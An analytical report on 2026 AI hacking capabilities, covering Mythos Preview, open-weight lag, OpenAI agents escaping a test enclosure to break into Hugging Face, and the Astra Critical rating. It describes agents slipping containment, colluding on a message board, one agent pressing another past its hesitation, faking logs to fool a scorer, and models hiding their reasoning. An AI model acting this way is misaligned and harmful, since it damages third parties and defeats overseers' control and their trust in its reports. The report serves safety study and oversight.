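Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that within a few weeks Mythos Preview found thousands of serious vulnerabilities that the software's developers did not know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. A 27-year-old vulnerability in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, would have let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting to that machine. Another was in FFmpeg, which many programs use to handle video. Automated testing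 tools had run the faulty line of code five million times without catching the problem.

The model found nearly all of these flaws without human guidance. Anthropic attributes this to the model's general skill at programming and reasoning. If that is right, any developer that makes a model much better at programming should expect it to become better at hacking too, even if the developer didn't intend that.

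Anthropic was more worried about the second skill. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) explain in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that the model could turn flaws into exploits and combine them into complete attacks, and that this ability was one of the company's main reasons for limiting access.

Anthropic had an interest in making its model sound formidable, so an outside check is useful. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about 15 hacking benchmarks, most of which test exploit-writing. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval from 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was two or three months ahead.

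The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited data transfer tool, had already used several AI scanners on it. Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms, and the lead maintainer saw no evidence that it did better than the earlier tools. Epoch AI concluded that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview improved more on judging which flaws were serious and on avoiding false alarms.

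This supports Anthropic's decision to some extent. Defenders mostly need to find flaws, and they already had decent tools for that. The clearest improvement was in exploiting flaws, which attackers also need to do. Exploits help defenders confirm that a flaw is real, which saves them a lot of checking, but defenders can get that benefit without the model being public.

### The AI Security Institute's simulated attack

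The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested whether the model could carry out an attack from start to finish. AISI gave it access to "The Last Ones", a simulated company network that AISI had built, and told it to attack. A complete takeover requires 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model was the first to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 of the 32 steps, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model.

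AISI then tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 of 10 for GPT-5.5. With so few attempts, that difference could be due to chance. But the newer version also completed "Cooling Tower", a second simulation that the earlier version had failed to complete, in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI pointed out that a later version of the same model can change the results without any new model release.

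No one defended either network, and the tests did not penalize the model for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it was inside, but that the tests could not show whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks that models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February it had shortened this estimate to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. Anyone who had used the November estimate to decide when to start building a safeguard would have been behind schedule within half a year.

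### The adaptation buffer

Anthropic expected other developers, including some that might be less careful, to have models with similar abilities before long, so it was trying to gain time. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), AI policy researcher Helen Toner calls this period an adaptation buffer. It begins when an ability first appears in the best models and ends when the ability becomes widely available. During that time, people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can still prepare.

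Toner argues that training the best model of the day costs more every year, but matching any given level of ability quickly gets cheaper. A task that needs a world-class computing cluster today may need only a good gaming chip a couple of years later. Someone who wants to keep an ability away from terrorists indefinitely therefore has to watch more and more people and machines, with less and less success. She compares this to a world where a nuclear weapon needs less uranium every year, until the traces in the soil make anyone with a large plot of land a suspect.

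The Knight First Amendment Institute points out that nuclear controls took an international inspectorate, a treaty, decades of diplomacy and military confrontation, even though nuclear weapons depend on enriched uranium, a scarce physical material.

Toner was responding to a proposal by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang to stop dangerous AI from spreading by tracking advanced chips, securing model weights and building in safeguards. She objects only to the aim of using these measures to block access permanently. She also criticises opponents of such controls who go no further than showing that the controls would fail, because the danger remains.

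Her alternative is to use the buffer to make attacks less harmful. For hacking, this could mean training the operators of power grids and water systems, building the best models into widely used security tools, and planning how an economy would recover from a major attack. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) made a similar case a year earlier in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*. They define adaptation as reducing the expected harm from an ability that has already spread to a given extent.

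Developers can lengthen a buffer by delaying the ability's spread for a while, for example by keeping the weights private. Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defenders, is an attempt to do this. Forecasters can also lengthen a buffer by identifying the ability sooner, so that work starts earlier. AISI's trend lines are meant to help with this, although in this case they gave too little warning.

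Toner acknowledges that this could fail. The buffer may be too short, or the necessary changes too hard. Someone may find a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking, as better tools once did for GPT-4 Turbo. She has much less confidence in adaptation if the danger comes from the AI system itself, since people have little experience with machines more capable than they are.

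### How long this buffer lasted

When the buffer ends depends on what counts as wide availability. In June 2026, two months after the announcement, Anthropic released a Mythos-class model, Claude Fable 5, to the general public with safeguards. If those safeguards work, the release need not end the buffer, because attackers still can't use the model for serious hacking while ordinary customers use its other abilities.

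Anyone can download and modify an open-weight model, so users can strip out its safeguards, and the developer can't monitor use or withdraw the model. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Zhipu AI released in June 2026, with older closed models. On short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best models from four months earlier. On longer simulated attacks, it matched a model from almost seven months earlier. For most of 2025, leading open-weight models had been 6 to 10 months behind.

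Counting from April 2026, a lag of four to seven months suggests that open models would match Mythos Preview between August and November. But AISI warned that its figures do not predict whether open models will repeat the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made. If Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend, and open models kept following the old trend at the same lag, they would need another seven months to catch up.

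| Assumption | When an open-weight model would match Mythos Preview |
|---|---|
| Lag of 4 to 7 months, as in mid-2026 | August to November 2026 |
| Lag of 6 to 10 months, as in 2025 | October 2026 to February 2027 |
| 7 months to return to the trend, then a lag of 4 to 7 | March to June 2027 |

The last row is rough because its two figures come from different sets of tests. Still, the table shows that a defender could reasonably have hoped for a year but could not safely have counted on more than four months.

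No open model had matched Mythos Preview by late July. The strongest candidate was Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Britain's UK AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, placed it "significantly below" the newest leading models in their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). But it did better than GLM-5.2, and The Decoder reports that Kimi K3's safeguards blocked neither exploit-writing nor simulated attacks. TechInformed reports that the model completed a simulated network attack and that Moonshot has since released its weights. Some of the capabilities that had alarmed people in April were therefore available to download well before any open model had all of them.

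On 30 September, Anthropic claimed that GLM-5.3, Zhipu's next open-weight model, had hacking abilities in the same class as Mythos (Ahmed, 2026, *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*). Anthropic is well placed to compare the models because it has both. But it also competes with Zhipu, and the claim suits its argument that powerful models need guarding.

A test from November points the same way. Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top* reports that the evaluation company Vals tested several models against two simulated company networks. An open-weight model from DeepSeek met 73% of the goals, compared with about 81% for GPT-6 Sol Daybreak, which OpenAI offers only to approved users. The gap was wider in the harder scenario, where DeepSeek's model met 21 of 31 goals and OpenAI's met 27. Each attempt cost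 two or three dollars with DeepSeek's model and between 17 and 46 dollars with OpenAI's.

Vals compared DeepSeek with a different restricted model, so its result doesn't confirm that any open model equals Mythos Preview. If Anthropic is right about GLM-5.3, the buffer lasted less than six months, which is about what AISI's plain lag implied and far less than the hopeful estimate. The evidence isn't conclusive, but a hospital deciding whether to postpone its security work should assume that the buffer is over.

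Meanwhile, the best closed models had become more capable. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that two newer OpenAI models took over a far better protected test network in every completed run. AISI disclosed this result on 1 December, when the buffer for that ability had only just begun.

### What defenders did with the time

Eleven organisations joined Anthropic at the launch of Project Glasswing, among them Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic also gave access to the model to more than 40 others that build or maintain critical software. It promised up to $100 million in usage credits and donated $4 million to open-source security groups.

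According to Epoch AI, 21 notable organisations publicly recorded 142% more serious vulnerabilities than the 2025 baseline in April and 262% more in May. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, said that Mythos Preview and other leading models had done the equivalent of a year's attack testing in under three weeks. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, considered Mythos Preview as good as elite human researchers, though the model found no new kinds of flaw.

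Some of this increase came from the $100 million of credits, which let the partners search much harder than before. They might have found many of the same flaws with older models already on sale. That possibility matters for judging whether the restriction was necessary, but it hardly matters for the purpose of a buffer, because a repaired flaw is equally useless to an attacker whichever model found it.

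Researchers have also tried to isolate the effect of access by comparing 13 large American firms in the project with 267 Chinese technology firms, which could not join. According to a social-media post about their paper, reproduced by Mediafax, the 13 disclosed about 120% more flaws than expected from the comparison, or roughly 36 extra per firm each month. Their own security teams went from finding about four flaws a month to finding 32. But Anthropic had chosen the firms, and large firms differ from small ones in many ways. In a comparison with 26 large firms outside China instead, the gain fell to about 40%.

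After a flaw is found, someone has to write a fix, and everyone who uses the software has to install it. Developers had repaired the three flaws that Anthropic described as examples in April, including those in OpenBSD and FFmpeg. For many others, Anthropic published only a cryptographic hash, which lets it prove later what it had found without revealing the details now. According to a daily.dev summary of Anthropic's technical post, over 99% of the flaws were still unrepaired at that point. That figure is from the first day, so it shows how much work lay ahead but little about how well the defenders did it. But volunteers maintain much of the world's open-source software, and Anthropic offered up to 25 times as much in credits for its own model as it gave in cash to the groups supporting them.

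The project also left a lot of people out. Many small software companies, hospitals and local governments had to wait for repairs to reach them through the products they used. JPMorganChase was the only bank among the launch partners, and Chinese firms got nothing directly, although fixes to widely used operating systems and browsers benefit people everywhere. One helpful side effect, according to the post in Mediafax, was that freelance researchers who had earned rewards for finding flaws in the 13 firms' software moved on to other companies' products.

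In late October, a burst of critical disclosures, including flaws in the GitLab software-development platform, became known as "Black October". Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, saw this as the moment when the cyber risks of AI began to materialise. He also cited a report that emergency responders were under strain, which he read as a sign that the system was working. The timing falls within the window implied by AISI's lag, but disclosures can surge because defenders are looking harder as well as because attackers have better models. Either way, the repairs were far from finished when the buffer was probably ending.

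### The case for learning by release

OpenAI has long released its models in stages because it believes society adapts to AI by using it. People discover what a model is good for, institutions adjust while the stakes are still fairly low, and the developer sees how people misuse the model, which may differ from what its testers imagined. Karnofsky argued in December 2024 that early, imperfect measures against AI risks are better than perfect ones that come late. A developer that keeps its model private until its safeguards are perfect may learn too late that it built the wrong ones.

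On this view, Project Glasswing has drawbacks. It gave a head start to some of the richest companies in the world, chosen by a firm that also sells to them. Thousands of people can search for flaws at once, so 50-odd organisations will miss some that a wider group would catch. A small company that has never used such a model may also doubt that it needs to change anything.

OpenAI's launch of GPT-5.5 that spring partly tested whether Anthropic had exaggerated the danger. GPT-5.5 did as well as the first version of Mythos Preview in AISI's simulated attack. No cyber catastrophe followed the launch, which some sceptics took as evidence of exaggeration. However, the version of Mythos Preview that the partners received was considerably better than GPT-5.5 at writing exploits. A few weeks without a known catastrophe are also weak evidence, since a careful intruder may stay hidden for months.

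Learning by release works best when mistakes are small and the developer can correct them. If users find a way around a closed model's filters, the developer can patch the filters and ban the accounts, but it can't retrieve stolen data. The case for learning by release is much weaker for open weights, because the developer can no longer do anything about the mistakes it discovers. It is also weaker when defence is slower than attack, and here, within weeks, a model could find flaws that would take maintainers much longer to repair.

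The two sides' positions overlap. Toner wants limited delays that people use to prepare, and she opposes withholding an ability permanently. Anthropic said from the start that it eventually wanted customers to use Mythos-class models at scale, and it planned to test its new safeguards on a less dangerous Opus model first, which would let it learn from a release at lower risk. Supporters of gradual release do not ask a developer to drop every safeguard on the first day. Both sides think that defenders need experience with a model before attackers have unrestricted access to it, but they disagree about how many defenders should get that experience and how soon.

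By autumn the companies' practices had also become more similar. On 6 October, Anthropic replaced the project's single group of partners with three tiers of access, and any qualifying security professional can apply for the tier that suits their work. In November, OpenAI announced GPT-6 Cyber, a model for security research, and offered it first to selected customers.

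## The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face during a capability test

Limiting who can use a model does not prevent harm the model does while its developer is still testing it. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. OpenAI was measuring how well the models could hack, in a test environment it had built to keep them off the internet, and nobody had told them to break into Hugging Face.

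In the test, ExploitGym, a model must break into a piece of software through a particular flaw and retrieve a hidden code as proof. OpenAI ran the models as agents, which use tools and work through a task on their own. To measure their full ability, the company left off the filters that block dangerous hacking requests from customers. In its technical report, OpenAI attributes most of the damage to a research model that it never planned to release and had trained to be persistent and work with other agents. GPT-5.6 Sol, a model of similar size that the company sold, played a smaller part.

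From 8 July, agents got past the enclosure's controls and reached the internet. They also found a way to leave messages for one another, although OpenAI had meant each to work alone. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, which also studies AI safety, examined the agents' records at OpenAI's offices. They counted roughly 1,200 agents on the improvised message board and more than 70,000 messages and files (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents, so most never joined the board. About 700 of those that did took part in the attack. Of the 533 active on the board as the attack spread, over 90% soon joined in.

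Many of these agents had tasks that were probably impossible. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board came from that group. The agents quickly worked out how to produce the hidden codes without solving the tasks, but in their written reasoning they assumed that the automatic scorer would check how they had got the codes. They broke into Hugging Face mainly to look for clues about the scorer. OpenAI's scorer made no such check, so the break-in did not raise their scores.

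### Who noticed, and how long it took

Hugging Face noticed the break-in before OpenAI did. It cut off the agents' access on 13 July, according to Dubach. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face went to law enforcement and disclosed the attack on 16 July, without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking about its own data. On 19 July an alert led OpenAI's staff to investigate agents' activity in the company's internal systems. A day later they found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and the two companies realised they were investigating the same incident.

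That alert came 11 days after the agents reached the internet. OpenAI connected its agents to the break-in nine days after they entered Hugging Face's production systems and a week after the attack ended. The agents had run code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

OpenAI had received warnings since the spring. On 8 May, an agent in training tried to get online to finish a task it could not otherwise do. By 26 May, other agents in training had got online, and around then an OpenAI team saw some of this activity and some of the messages between agents. On 27 June, a security tool flagged an ExploitGym run, but the staff on call advised that the run did not need to stop. On 5 July, after agents had overloaded an internal service, responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of it. OpenAI repaired the faults it had found and restarted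 its hacking tests on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet a day later.

The people leading the July response did not understand the significance of the message board, although another team had seen it in use in May. DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, a reprinted New York Times report, describes emails in which two employees warned executives, months before the break-in, that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. A spokesperson told the Times that OpenAI takes such reports seriously but needs to move faster on security.

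Outsiders have checked only part of this history. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the METR and Redwood researchers to cover only 7 to 13 July, which leaves out most of the warnings. They worked on site for six days in total, unpaid, and OpenAI could redact anything not already public. They stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it. A reader commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* objected to the terms and wanted OpenAI to give investigators the kind of access and editorial independence that the US National Transportation Safety Board has. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents,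 which it thinks could take weeks or months.

### An enclosure built for the ability that testers expect

OpenAI says its controls balanced security against usefulness, based on its understanding of the threat at the time. Any developer has to make a similar judgement before a test. The enclosure must be strong enough to contain the model, but the developer is running the test because it doesn't know what the model can do.

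Hacking tests make this much worse. Unlike skill in virology, which can't help a model leave a virology exam, skill at finding unknown flaws in software can be used on the software that contains the model, as happened in July. Developers also have to strengthen the enclosure as models improve. The AI Security Institute estimated in February that the length of hacking tasks models can complete doubles every 4.7 months. At that rate, an enclosure last strengthened a year ago has to hold models that can complete tasks nearly six times as long as models could then.

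Good elicitation makes a test more dangerous, because testers remove safeguards and give the model more time. After the incident, OpenAI found that the models' tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when OpenAI ran the test with the tools and instructions that come with ChatGPT. A developer can't rely on that setup, because the instructions might also hide some of the model's ability. Cutting off every tool and outside service can hide ability too, because a model that can't install software may fail a task that a real attacker would complete.

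Monitoring a model doesn't weaken it, so it avoids this problem. OpenAI already had automated monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works, but they were not running on these tests. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI estimates that its monitoring system as of late August would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in. That estimate may be somewhat generous, because OpenAI had by then used what it learned from the incident to make its monitors better at catching this kind of behaviour. An alert also helps only if somebody stops the test, and nobody stopped it on 27 June.

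OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* also left a gap here. It required safeguards before deployment for a model rated High, and during development as well for a model that reached Critical, the level above. But developers learn a model's level by testing it, so this rule may offer no protection during the tests that would show it was needed. A developer can close the gap by assuming the model is at a higher level until the results are in, as OpenAI later did with its Astra model.

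Even that would sometimes be too late. Agents first got onto the internet in May, before the tests that led to the break-in. They were still being trained with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. OpenAI later reviewed one such run and found that agents increasingly probed systems they were not supposed to touch, and that some were rewarded for it. This supports Barnett and Thiergart's warning that training a model may itself be dangerous.

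The agents also tried to interfere with the evidence. In roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, Wijk and colleagues found that agents had successfully faked some of the recorded actions, always on a small scale and to fool the automatic scorer. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see. Both statements could be true if the researchers and OpenAI worked from different records, but a developer that bases a threshold decision on transcripts needs to know which records it can trust.

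### Escapes at other companies

On 30 July, nine days after OpenAI admitted its part in the break-in, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had breached three organisations during hacking tests it had set up incorrectly. The tests dated back to April and involved models including Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026). DT Next reported that Google and Meta have also revealed that advanced models escaped their tests and attacked other systems without the companies' knowledge.

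OpenAI has had the most known incidents, about a dozen. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former employee who now runs the AI Futures Project, blames very bad security and sloppy training. He thinks the problem is in some sense specific to OpenAI, though he adds that other companies are not much better. The count also depends on how hard each company looks and how much it tells the public. All four companies learned of an attack only after their models had carried it out, which suggests that they all trusted their enclosures too much.

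OpenAI had another breach in September, after two months of work on stricter containment, though it was far smaller than the one in July. An agent used a gap in the company's internet restrictions to ask a public chatbot a question, and OpenAI paused training of its most capable models, as Mowshowitz recounts in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*.

### What a safety case for training has to show

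In August, OpenAI extended its monitoring to all training and testing in which models at or above the level of GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the company aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of a concern. If staff cannot show that a serious alert is false within another 30 minutes, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. On 27 June, the staff on call had to decide for themselves whether to pause.

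On 28 September OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, guidelines for what a developer should write down before starting or continuing a frontier reinforcement-learning run. Safety cases normally concern whether a system is safe enough to deploy, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) explain in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*. OpenAI applies them earlier, to the decision whether to train, when the model is still changing.

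The developer's argument must give evidence that alignment training isn't teaching the model to misbehave, that a misbehaving model could not get out of containment, and that somebody monitoring it would notice and stop it if it did. OpenAI had no such written argument when it restarted its hacking tests on 7 July, but its later reports contain enough to sketch what one would have had to address.

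| Claim | Evidence at OpenAI on 7 July |
|---|---|
| Training has not taught the model to break its limits | Agents had been getting around limits in training since May |
| The enclosure will hold | OpenAI had repaired the faults it knew of, but agents had recently taken control of an internal service |
| Staff will notice a failure and stop it in time | The monitors that read models' reasoning did not cover these tests, and staff had let a flagged run continue |

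It would have been hard to write a convincing case from this. But the people who decided to restart did not have all of it, so writing a case would have helped only if it had made somebody collect what the different teams knew. The guidelines are meant to force that kind of search. Bu (卜) explains in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a report for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, that someone from another team must look for holes in the case and write a dissent with a separate estimate of the risk. The training team must answer the dissent. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any one of them can veto the run. If a new problem undermines the case, OpenAI must be ready to pause every run that relies on that case.

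The guidelines also call for an automatic pause if nobody responds to a priority alert in time, and for transcripts that nobody can alter. OpenAI would publish its findings after a serious incident. These measures are sensible responses to what went wrong in July, but they leave the decision to senior staff at a company that wants to release its models. Executives there had put the schedule first when two employees complained.

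OpenAI describes a fully rigorous safety case as an "aspirational north star" and doubts that it can yet match aviation or nuclear power because of "the emergent complexity at each new level of AI capability". An aircraft maker can bend a wing until it breaks and expect the next wing built from the same drawings to behave similarly. A developer about to start a training run, however, has to make its case for a model that does not exist yet, using evidence from older models that may behave differently.

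It is also hard to estimate how much protection several layers provide together. Suppose, for illustration, that an enclosure fails in one run out of 100 and monitors miss one escape out of 100. If these failures are independent, an escape goes unnoticed once in 10,000 runs. But a model clever enough to escape may also be better at avoiding the monitors. If the monitors miss half of all escapes, one goes unnoticed every 200 runs, which is 50 times as often. Nobody has enough experience with such escapes to know which figure is closer.

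There is already some reason to worry about the monitors. In late November, Business Standard's *AI safety debate intensifies as researchers warn of risks, UN seeks rules* reported claims by unnamed sources that some advanced internal models at AI companies had shown signs of hiding their reasoning or writing misleading versions of it. To reduce this risk, OpenAI's guidelines advise hiding a model's reasoning from the automatic graders that reward it, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, because a model that loses rewards for what it writes in its reasoning may learn to write something else.

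### Reviews from training to release

The September guidelines covered only reinforcement learning. On 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) extended the approach to a model's whole lifecycle, which it divides into research, use by employees, and release to customers. A model must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage. During research, when OpenAI knows least about how a model will behave, it relies mainly on containment and monitoring, and it now trains frontier models without live internet access. As a model gains freedom, OpenAI relies more on evidence that it behaves well. OpenAI also monitors all internal use of frontier models with tools, because it no longer thinks containment is enough by itself.

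OpenAI continuously tests its enclosure by having teams of its strongest models try to break out. This is far more demanding than an audit by people, but it has the same weakness as other red-teaming, because the enclosure will have to hold models stronger than any available to attack it today. A partial solution in the September guidelines is to save copies of a model during training and use them to attack the enclosure it is training in. Developers would then learn about a growing ability during the run, provided it grows gradually enough for them to react.

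On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, to assess its models and safeguards during training and internal use. Apollo is sending six people for four months and will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* welcomes the choice of assessors but objects that they will have less than the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September.

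### Preparing late and learning from the break-in

The simplest reading of the incident is that OpenAI prepared too late. It had working monitors but did not use them on the tests where it had deliberately weakened its other safeguards. Despite two months of warnings, it had no clear rule about who should stop a run. The remedy required fairly little extra computing. OpenAI estimates that its expanded monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed for the activity it covers. After the break-in, the company shut down all work on the research model, paused some of its most important training for two weeks and held back its largest planned run. The last two decisions were partly due to its concerns about Astra.

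Some of what went wrong, though, would have been very difficult to foresee. OpenAI calls the break-in the first known case of a group of automated agents attacking someone without authorisation. A plan written at the start of 2026 might well have covered one agent escaping from one test, but probably not hundreds of agents in separate tests sharing discoveries and dividing up the work, or one agent treating another's message as permission. In one exchange, an agent had paused because it had recognised in its reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was unauthorised. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first went ahead. OpenAI is now building training exercises that teach models to distrust such instructions, and it is hard to see how it would have known to build them without an example.

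People also often act on a real incident when they wouldn't act on an imagined one. The break-in got monitors added to the tests, which two employees' emails had failed to do.

I find the case for learning from experience weaker here than it first looks, because OpenAI could have learned most of this in May. Agents in training were already leaving each other messages and getting onto the internet then, though they had done much less damage. A developer that wants to learn from mistakes has to investigate the small ones. OpenAI also didn't need to predict a swarm of agents in order to monitor its tests and decide who could stop them, because both measures would help against many kinds of escape.

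Luck also helped limit the damage. The agents were looking for clues about a scorer, and Hugging Face's staff caught them within days. The same nine-day delay could have led to far more damage if the agents had pursued a more harmful aim or the victim had had weaker defences.

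## OpenAI's Astra and the Critical cyber threshold, August to November 2026

On 7 August 2026, 18 days after discovering that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, OpenAI announced that another unreleased model, Astra, might have reached Critical, the highest danger level in its safety rules. Astra had played no part in the break-in. The rules required OpenAI to halt development at the Critical level until it had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI began releasing Astra on 3 September.

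### Two levels and a promise to halt

OpenAI set out the rule in version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, dated April 2025. The framework covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves AI. It is meant to address harm on the scale of thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Each field has two thresholds, High and Critical.

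A model is High in cybersecurity if it removes a bottleneck that limits attackers today, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. It is Critical if, with suitable tools, it can do either of two things. The first is to find unknown flaws in many hardened, real-world critical systems and build working exploits of every severity, with no human help. The second is to devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target, given only a general goal. Roughly, a High model makes familiar attacks cheaper and more common, while a Critical model creates an unprecedented danger. OpenAI's examples of that danger included hacking military systems, industrial systems and OpenAI's own infrastructure.

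For a High model, the framework requires security controls, safeguards against misuse before release, and safeguards against misbehaviour by the model before large-scale use inside the company. For a Critical model, its only instruction is to "halt further development" until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards and security controls. This if-then commitment therefore leaves the required safeguards and controls undefined.

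OpenAI wrote that it would start work on safeguards once a model looked likely to cross a threshold, and that it expected to update the framework again before any of its models reached Critical. The halt clause doesn't specify whether it applies to a model that *might* be Critical, or whether a halt covers testing and safety research as well as training. An internal advisory group recommends whether safeguards are sufficient, and OpenAI's leadership decides, with oversight from a board committee.

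### From High to Critical in 208 days

OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity on 5 February 2026, when it released GPT-5.3-Codex and applied the rating as a precaution. It also treated its GPT-5.6 models, which include Sol, as High, and reported in their system card that they did not reach Critical, the top level.

Astra did much better in tests in early August, and on the night of 6 August OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical threshold. OpenAI's announcement the next day, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), lists stricter internal controls on Astra, including isolated test environments, limits on network access, better protection of the weights, and monitoring of every use of Astra as an agent. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet these controls and let the rest continue.

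OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) followed on 18 August. Many Astra training and testing jobs were still waiting to move to more secure systems, and OpenAI was moving its safety research first. The company also promised to "evolve" the framework, a change that Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) describes as a rewrite.

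| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did | Days since the first High rating |
|---|---|---|
| 5 February | Rated a model High in cybersecurity for the first time | 0 |
| 7 August | Announced that it could not rule out Critical for Astra | 183 |
| 18 August | Announced changes to the framework | 194 |
| 28 August | Restarted the large training run it had held back | 204 |
| 1 September | Confirmed that Astra was Critical | 208 |
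| 3 September | Began releasing Astra | 210 |

### Did OpenAI follow the halt clause?

OpenAI first publicly stated what safeguards a Critical model needs in *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September. The safeguards must robustly stop malicious users from using the model to get exploits for unknown flaws in hardened critical systems or to carry out whole attacks on hardened targets. They must also quickly detect and contain harmful actions that the model takes on its own, both during development and after release. OpenAI had listed particular controls on 7 August, and by 18 August it had defined stronger security requirements and begun to put them in place. It may have had private drafts earlier, but on the public record it wrote the standard in August, after it had trained the model that needed one.

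On a literal reading, OpenAI probably complied, because it had specified safeguards by the time it formally rated Astra Critical on 1 September. On a stricter reading, it should have stopped all Astra development on 7 August, because the model already had the ability and nobody had published a standard for it. OpenAI paused only the work that did not meet its new controls.

If listing the controls on 7 August was enough to satisfy the clause, as OpenAI could argue, then the clause could never stop development for longer than it takes to write a list. Other parts of the framework set a more demanding test, requiring the safeguards for a Critical model to reduce the risk sufficiently during development, but OpenAI's leadership also decides when a model has met it.

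In 2025, OpenAI had also expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, but it did not. *Path to Astra* uses the 2025 definition of the threshold and mentions no new version. OpenAI never firmly committed to the update, but its expectation shows that it saw the need to write the standard first.

OpenAI stopped a good deal of other work that summer, but it is hard to tell how much of this was because of the threshold. After the break-in, it suspended the use of frontier models in its research clusters for runs that could execute code or reach the internet, then restored them job by job. The two-week pause in reinforcement learning covered the latest models it planned to release, and included some of Astra's training. On 18 August, OpenAI attributed the slowdown to both the break-in and the evidence about Astra, while *Path to Astra* attributed the two-week pause to the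 break-in alone. OpenAI held back some larger training runs for later versions of Astra for longer, and was still holding back some small experimental runs on 1 September.

### The evidence for the rating

OpenAI had stronger grounds for this rating than any developer had for the biological ratings of 2025, because testers can confirm hacking ability by checking whether a model's exploit works on the target. Anthropic's trial of weapons planning could not have confirmed the ability it was designed to test.

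OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes how the company's experts gave Astra the source code of a widely used browser and told it to find unknown flaws and break in. The experts could step in for safety but could not offer ideas. Astra could search the web and run up to 64 helper agents. It succeeded after 29 hours, but the experts then found that this build lacked some of the protections in the public version. Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt its attack to the official release. In a separate test, Astra took 12 hours to find a way to gain higher privileges on a hardened operating system.

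Astra's most impressive score in the card was 100% on ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. This score is less informative because Astra had probably seen some of the flaws during training. In one task, it failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, recalled a different published one and used that instead. OpenAI therefore built a new set of 20 flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra still did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it found and exploited two flaws that nobody had reported.

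| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse-engineering programs without their source code, best of four attempts | 68.7% | 99.2% |
| Breaking software similar to parts of OpenAI's own enclosures | 1 of 22 | 10 of 22 |
| Attacking real software and hardware (run by Irregular) | 34 of 226 | 86 of 226 |
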